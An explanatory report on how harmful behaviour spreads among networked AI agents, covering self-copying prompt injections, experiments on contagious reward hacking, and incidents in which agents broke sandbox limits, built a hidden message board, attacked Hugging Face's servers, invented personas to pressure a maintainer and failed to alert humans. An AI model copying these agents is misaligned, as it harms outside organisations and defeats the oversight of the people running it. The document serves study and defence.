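Suppose an infected agent contacts 10 others an hour, has a 2% chance of infecting each one and runs for 10 hours before someone cleans it up. Then *R* = 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2. One case leads to two, then four, and the tenth generation has about 1,000. If the chance is 0.8% instead, *R* is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about five on average before it dies out.

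Faster clean-up works just as well. At a 2% chance of transmission per contact, cleaning up after four hours also gives an *R* of 0.8. But agents can communicate much faster than people, and if each made 100 contacts an hour, someone would have to clean them up within half an hour to keep *R* below 1. When *R* is 2 and agents meet at random, immunising just over half of them is enough to stop the growth.

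### Instructions that copy themselves

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious prompt could copy itself between connected language models, much like a computer virus. They called this "Prompt Infection". Researchers have since tested the attack on newer models and on agents that keep memories.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Each agent acted for a user and could post in a forum, send private messages and trade. In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message that asked for its user's private data and told it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at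 the victims' expense, until the agents reached their action limits.

Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so it kept moving but didn't multiply. Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce its attacks. That is too strong in this case, because a tester could send the message to one agent and see whether it obeyed, although that wouldn't reveal the loop or its cost. The post describes individual cases and doesn't report how often such attacks fail.

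Microsoft Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections in a simulated marketplace, though the same attacks worked on smaller models. GPT-5 struggled in the network tests. The two tests differed in model and attack as well as setting, so comparing them can't show that being in a network made the difference.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that an agent adopts and then persuades other agents to adopt. They had a language model write many versions of each "virus", kept the ones that spread best and had the model rewrite those. They then infected one agent in a team of six coding agents. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread well, and some Claude Haiku 4.5 agents dropped their coding task to plan a whale translation project. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash,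 DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some agents saved it in the file that defines their identity, which the model reads every time it starts. These agents passed it to the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. If an idea spreads with probability *p* at each meeting, the number of agents carrying it tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others (the same condition as *R* > 1), so at 55% two meetings per agent are enough. But the researchers had selected these ideas for their ability to spread, and most of the agents had nothing else to do. When agents had tasks, many got distracted and did not pass the idea on.

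Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk from self-spreading ideas is "real but currently limited", mainly because it is easy to reduce. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to breed ideas that could overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. On a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the ideas failed to spread unless the researchers combined them with conventional malware. On the real Moltbook, there were several attempts to spread such ideas but no very successful outbreak.

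This is fairly good evidence that operators can protect agents they control, but weaker evidence about agents whose operators never add the warning. The researchers also note that attackers now rarely need a self-spreading idea, because taking over one agent in a coding team usually gives access to the machine they all share. If companies give each agent separate permissions, as they probably should, attackers may have more reason to move from agent to agent. A large outbreak would be hard to clean up, since any agents that remained infected could reinfect the rest.

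A warning helps only if the agent can recognise what it is being warned about. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one of six agents a prompt that biased it towards a particular concept, though the text had no apparent connection to that concept. The bias reached the other agents through their messages. It weakened as it spread but stayed above the normal level throughout the network. The same method could also make other agents less truthful on a multiple-choice test. A person or a warned agent would see little to object to in the messages that spread the bias.

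Hidden influence of this kind may not be reliable enough to be a major threat yet. In a related effect, a model picks up another model's preferences by training on its innocuous-looking output, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a standard version of this had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. This is only indirect evidence about messages between agents, which influence a model through its prompt rather than its training.

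### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can spread through a group of agents without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, recording the designs and predictions before collecting the data. Reward hacking means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions banned tricks to pass the test and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could either stop and explain or submit correct code that failed the test.

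Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

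Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

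An accepted cheat shows other agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Every honest solution had failed the test, so even a rejected cheat gave them something new to try.

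The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but only weakly to new agents. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect seems to have depended on staying in the same conversation, so starting a new one would largely remove it.

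Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater's code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were less effective when agents had evidence that the people or software in charge approved of the cheating. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

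Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw its six neighbours' latest code, none of it labelled as accepted. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents cheated 44% of the time if at least one neighbour cheated, and 2% of the time otherwise. On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

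The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about four-fifths of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Every problem had a faulty test that no honest program could pass, so the 94% figure doesn't measure how often agents would copy a cheat when honest work could succeed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have copied one another without anyone planting an example, although Anderson says it is not yet clear how strong that spread was.

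### Where the comparison with disease fails

The reproduction number assumes that an outbreak grows from its first case, but cheating can start in many places at once. In Vaid's networks, the planted cheater had at most six neighbours that could copy it, or about 3% of the agents free to choose. In the first round after it cheated, 11% cheated, so most of these agents had not copied it. The 2% rate for agents without a cheating neighbour must therefore include rounds or networks in which cheating was rarer, and comparing it with 44% probably overstates how much agents copied. Removing the first cheater would have helped only a little. One cause of cheating without copying may be frustration with honest methods. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record.

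The simple formula also gives every contact the same chance of infection. With GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17% to 58%. If each further cheat had the same independent effect, three would have raised the rate to about 89%, but they raised it to only 68%. Some agents apparently resist however many examples they see. The chance that an agent copies the same code also changes with the label next to it.

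In the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some ideas kept spreading just as well after they had lost their original content. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended up as a reminder that the agents depended on Linux. Such changes would thwart an attacker who wanted a specific outcome, but the operator would still have a network full of agents passing on strange instructions.

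An average also hides how much an agent's position matters. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false statements from central agents spread faster and further than those from agents at the edge, which often did not spread. Cases may also be hard to count. In the simulations of 18 to 42 agents in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), many changes of belief left no trace in what the agents wrote.

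Resistance to attacks can also spread between agents. On Microsoft's platform, the researchers' attacks set off a discussion, after which one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these norms before they had faced any attack.

### Why more suspicion is not enough

Agents that are too trusting spread false information, but making them more suspicious can lead them to believe false accusations against other agents too readily. In another of Microsoft's tests, researchers got one agent to post a false warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented evidence against the target, and one that called the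 thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

Checking with others doesn't always help either. The researchers created three fake agents with official-sounding names. The fakes contacted victims about a made-up audit and vouched for one another. Many victims looked for confirmation, got it from the other fakes and disclosed private information. A few refused, and one wrote that several agents agreeing with one another didn't prove their authority.

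Anthropic measured how well Claude models notice a liar. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Newer models did better. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%.

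Liars may be harder to catch in practice than in Anthropic's test with four scouts. The forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* points out that there could be many more sources and that some could agree on a false story. Anthropic compared the models with a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. That rule could throw out an honest scout if two of the four told the same lie.

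An agent that learned from this experiment to distrust any agent that disagrees with the rest would do badly in Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, where one member of a group may have the fact that shows the others are wrong. Suppose 100 reports contradict what most agents believe, and 40 of them are true. An agent that dismisses them all misses the 40 true reports, which in a hospital might include the only report that a drug label has been misread. An agent that believes them all accepts 60 false ones. Making agents more suspicious in general only trades one kind of error for the other.

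To reduce both kinds of error, an agent needs a way to judge which reports to believe, such as checking the source's past accuracy or looking for independent evidence. People rely partly on reputations, courts and colleagues who remember past conduct. Anthropic notes that agents still lack equivalents, so an agent caught lying may be trusted no less afterwards.

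## The attack on Hugging Face and other real incidents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone on a test. Nobody had planted the first error or cheat, as researchers did in most experiments on how errors and cheating spread.

Two accounts of the attack came out on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

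### From a note in May to an alert in July

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program, which it must use to retrieve a secret string called the "flag". OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of what other agents were doing.

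The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and started leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used information from this improvised message board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access.

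OpenAI had more chances to stop the agents. On June 26, the agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert the next day led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out completely. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response to the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

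On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, says the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task. They could have submitted the flags it produced and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

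On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

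Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop the test. On July 20, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on July 16.

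OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

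### Four causes

OpenAI gives four causes: tasks that the agents couldn't solve, rewards for cheating during training, habits learned from working in teams, and goals that agents adopted from one another.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. It cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be at least 269. That is more than the 198 unsolved tasks, but both figures could be right. OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

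The agents' persistence made this worse. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and the agents that reasoned most were the most likely to end up on the board. They rarely gave up, and the test did not reward them for reporting that a task was broken.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common over the run.

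The third cause is more speculative. OpenAI trains its models to divide work using an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own communication channel, and OpenAI believes they were generalising from their training in teams. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it was inferred from old transcripts. The company has not reported training a similar model without the team training to see whether the behaviour disappears.

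The fourth cause most clearly requires a group. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it. METR quotes an agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

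METR did not investigate how training shaped the agents, so it can't confirm the second and third causes. It puts more weight on the circumstances of the test. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, and some had budgets that lasted for days, which gave them time to find one another and organise.

### Whether the agents wanted answers

OpenAI mostly describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on July 11. Each agent could have more than one reason.

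| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have mentioned both the scorer and solutions or earlier attempts. When the model had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

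METR's explanation fits the events better. By July 11, the agents had been able to produce correct flags for more than two days, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little use for stolen answers. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The disagreement may be partly about timing, because the agents' first requests, on July 8, were for published material about the tests. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might show both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail.

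How to prevent such an attack depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get answers, keeping answers off the internet would help. If they were trying to fool the scorer, telling them that any correct flag would pass might have prevented the attack, but only by letting them cheat successfully on the first night.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find useful records and thought it could help the "broader ecosystem". Some agents began to collect credentials and gain access for the group's general use, which is relevant to the claim that swarms drift towards larger goals.

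### Agents that refused, and one that used a veto

Agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules, but this rarely stopped them. OpenAI found some that did stop, including one that saw others taking control of Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join. METR describes another that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but carried on using stolen credentials.

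In one case, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. Because this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the plan, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it has the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and first extracted data from the company's servers, so the same agent may have objected to sending a misleading email even though it had broken into a company.

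The agents therefore did have ethical limits, though in odd places, and a group could presumably shift them in either direction. A veto stopped the email, but another agent set aside its doubts about something much worse after a "GO" message.

No agent reported the problem to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. An agent that withdraws without reporting the problem does no harm itself, but it leaves hundreds of others to continue.

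Agents often tried to evade automated security checks and the scorer, but METR found only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people.

### What the message board added

Single agents did a lot of the damage. Two agents independently broke out of the first layer of their sandboxes, and one agent found the credentials and extracted the first data from Hugging Face. With tens of thousands of agents trying, some might have broken in without a message board.

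But the board made a successful attack much more likely by letting agents combine their discoveries. Suppose that breaking into a company takes two separate discoveries, and that each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that any of them will is about 0.07%. If they share everything, the two discoveries can come from different agents. Each discovery has about a 50% chance of being made by at least one agent (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰), so the chance of getting both is about 25%. Once that happens, all 700 can break in. Real discoveries aren't independent like this, but the attack on Hugging Face did combine the work of several agents.

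The group could also run experiments that no single agent could. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't use the scorer's response. With the board, agents that were running out of budget could submit first and let the others see what happened. Some took part in riskier experiments for the group's benefit. One promised to report back after trying something that might crash its own run, but it never posted again. Other agents soon warned against repeating the test. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

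Work on the board also remained in use after the agents that had done it were gone. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this new agent. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have been enough to prevent this.

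The agents often coordinated poorly, though. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures. This was a small step towards the trust that agents usually lack. But a signature proves only who sent an order, not that the sender had the right to give it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

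METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The obvious way to find out would be to rerun the test with the board closed, but nobody has reported doing so. The board fairly clearly turned an attack by a few agents into one by hundreds and led some agents to do things they had hesitated to do. It is much less clear that Hugging Face would have been safe without it.

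### How far to trust the two accounts

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. This scope left out the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also had no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether the model's agents would have behaved differently if their tasks had been solvable or they had worked without peers.

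The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught any.

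OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

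These limits affect some findings much more than others. The figures for the size of the group are probably about right, because METR took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. The claims about motives and deception are weaker because they depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts. OpenAI's explanation of how training contributed is weaker still, because no outsider has checked it.

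### Whether ordinary safeguards would have prevented it

After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The post and one passage of the technical report attribute this drop to the ChatGPT set-up. Another passage of the report instead names Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

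This is reassuring about the products that most people use, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large group of agents. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates. If, for example, 10% of agents would compromise outside systems without the safeguards, 0.1% would still do so with them, which is 20 agents in a test of 20,000. Any of the 20 could share what it had found, although the other agents would presumably be less willing to use it.

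OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards out of the test. Developers will always want to know what a model can do without them, so the most capable agents may often run with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on such tests, and California has sued the company over the attack.

### A Mythos 5 agent that posed as several people

On July 28, nine days after OpenAI's alert, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

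A single Mythos 5 agent did most of this. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and it invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. Mistakes in some prompts made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules, much as broken tasks had at OpenAI. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so these mistakes can't be the whole explanation. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

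Interaction between agents played a small part. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI's message board began in a similar way, but AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert, and no large group formed. The worst behaviour required only one agent. That agent's false identities gave it some of the persuasive power of a group, like the three fake agents that vouched for one another in Microsoft's tests.

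### Spying through subagents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work.

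The operators used an orchestrator that divided each attack into small technical jobs for subagents. This made the campaign faster because many jobs could run at once. It also meant that a subagent might receive nothing that looked worse than a routine security check. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests offers little protection if none of the requests it receives looks harmful, so this is a real example of a safety property that individual agents can have without the whole system having it.

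It is less clear that the subagents' contact with one another mattered. A person could have concealed the purpose just as well by giving the same small jobs to one agent in separate conversations, though this would have been slower. The agents were also doing roughly what their operators wanted. The campaign is therefore evidence that groups of agents make deliberate misuse easier, but it provides little evidence about whether they would act against the people running them.

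### Anthropic's cases of single agents

By contrast, a single agent is enough to explain most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During tests and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

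Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had already been searching transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models for more serious failures. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources, although models had taken advantage of sandboxes that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents that worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so that behavior doesn't depend on having peers. Anthropic described the effects of its own cases as minimal. The effects may have been small partly because its agents had no message board for sharing what they found. But the models, tasks and safeguards also differed from OpenAI's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from agents working as a group.

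## Failures in finance, power grids and military decisions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face copied some private code, and the company locked them out within three days. Agents that caused similar trouble inside a payment system or a power grid could do far more harm, because operators there have less time to stop a failure and fewer ways to undo it.

### What makes a setting critical

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such settings in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. One of his main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought that the valve was shut and that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

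In Perrow's terms, a system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step quickly forces the next, leaving no time to notice a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. Extra safety devices may not prevent this, because each one adds parts that can interact.

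Agents can make a system more complex, because those that share an environment affect one another in unplanned ways. They can also make it more tightly coupled, because replacing a clerk who takes an hour with an agent that takes a second removes an hour of slack.

Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but rarely have serious accidents. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so it is more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for estimating the risk.

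A setting is critical for AI agents to the extent that it is tightly coupled, moves too fast for people to react, and has few substitutes and irreversible effects. An online shop's pricing system may be tightly coupled and very fast, but customers can shop elsewhere and the shop can refund them. A hospital's power supply has few substitutes once the backup fuel runs out, and deaths from an outage are irreversible.

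### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented failure of interacting automated systems in a critical setting is the "flash crash" of 2010. The programs involved followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's agents. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published the main account that September.

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. The contracts track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while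 an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions for long, so at about 2:41 they began selling too. With few other buyers left, they mostly sold to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

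This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to *V* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute. Each minute's volume is then *V* plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume. If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *V*. If *k* is 10, it settles at 10 times *V*. If *k* is above about 11, 0.09*k* exceeds 1 and volume keeps growing, like an outbreak with a reproduction number above 1, so the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts.

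By 2:45, the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had started to return, and the price soon began to recover.

Individual shares were still in trouble because many firms' programs had stopped trading when prices moved further than their safety limits allowed. Stopping was sensible for any one firm, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders then met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. According to TraderPlanet, which reproduces parts of the regulators' account, exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier.

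The crash combined a cascade, in which selling led to more selling, with a correlated failure, in which the same fall in prices triggered similar safety limits at many firms.

The evidence that the programs made the fall worse is stronger than the evidence for any one trigger. CME, which runs the E-Mini market, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while they were being filled and that more than half were filled as prices recovered. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

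In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva write that the crash cost about $1 trillion. That figure is better understood as market value that disappeared for a few minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. Some investors lost money, but the crash was not a catastrophe, mainly because most of its effects were reversible.

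### How trading halts help

A trading halt stops automated programs from reacting to one another and gives people time to find out whether a price is real. After 2010, US regulators required a five-minute pause in any share whose price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

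Halts can also cause confusion. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading, which probably discouraged some from buying. Halts also work only where somebody controls the marketplace. An exchange can stop trading and cancel trades, but nobody has that power over every agent that can move money.

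### What financial authorities expect from AI agents

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI in financial markets within about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in those markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) described the risks as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". In November, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

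These warnings mostly concern what agents might do later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) found that trading firms use more autonomous types of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, because their outputs are hard to predict and keep within limits. If agents start to beat older models in tests, firms may let them trade more directly, which would increase the risk that many agents act alike.

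The Bank's committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in October, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A survey of this kind counts an agent that files invoices the same as one that moves millions of pounds, so these figures do not show how many firms use agents in systemically important functions.

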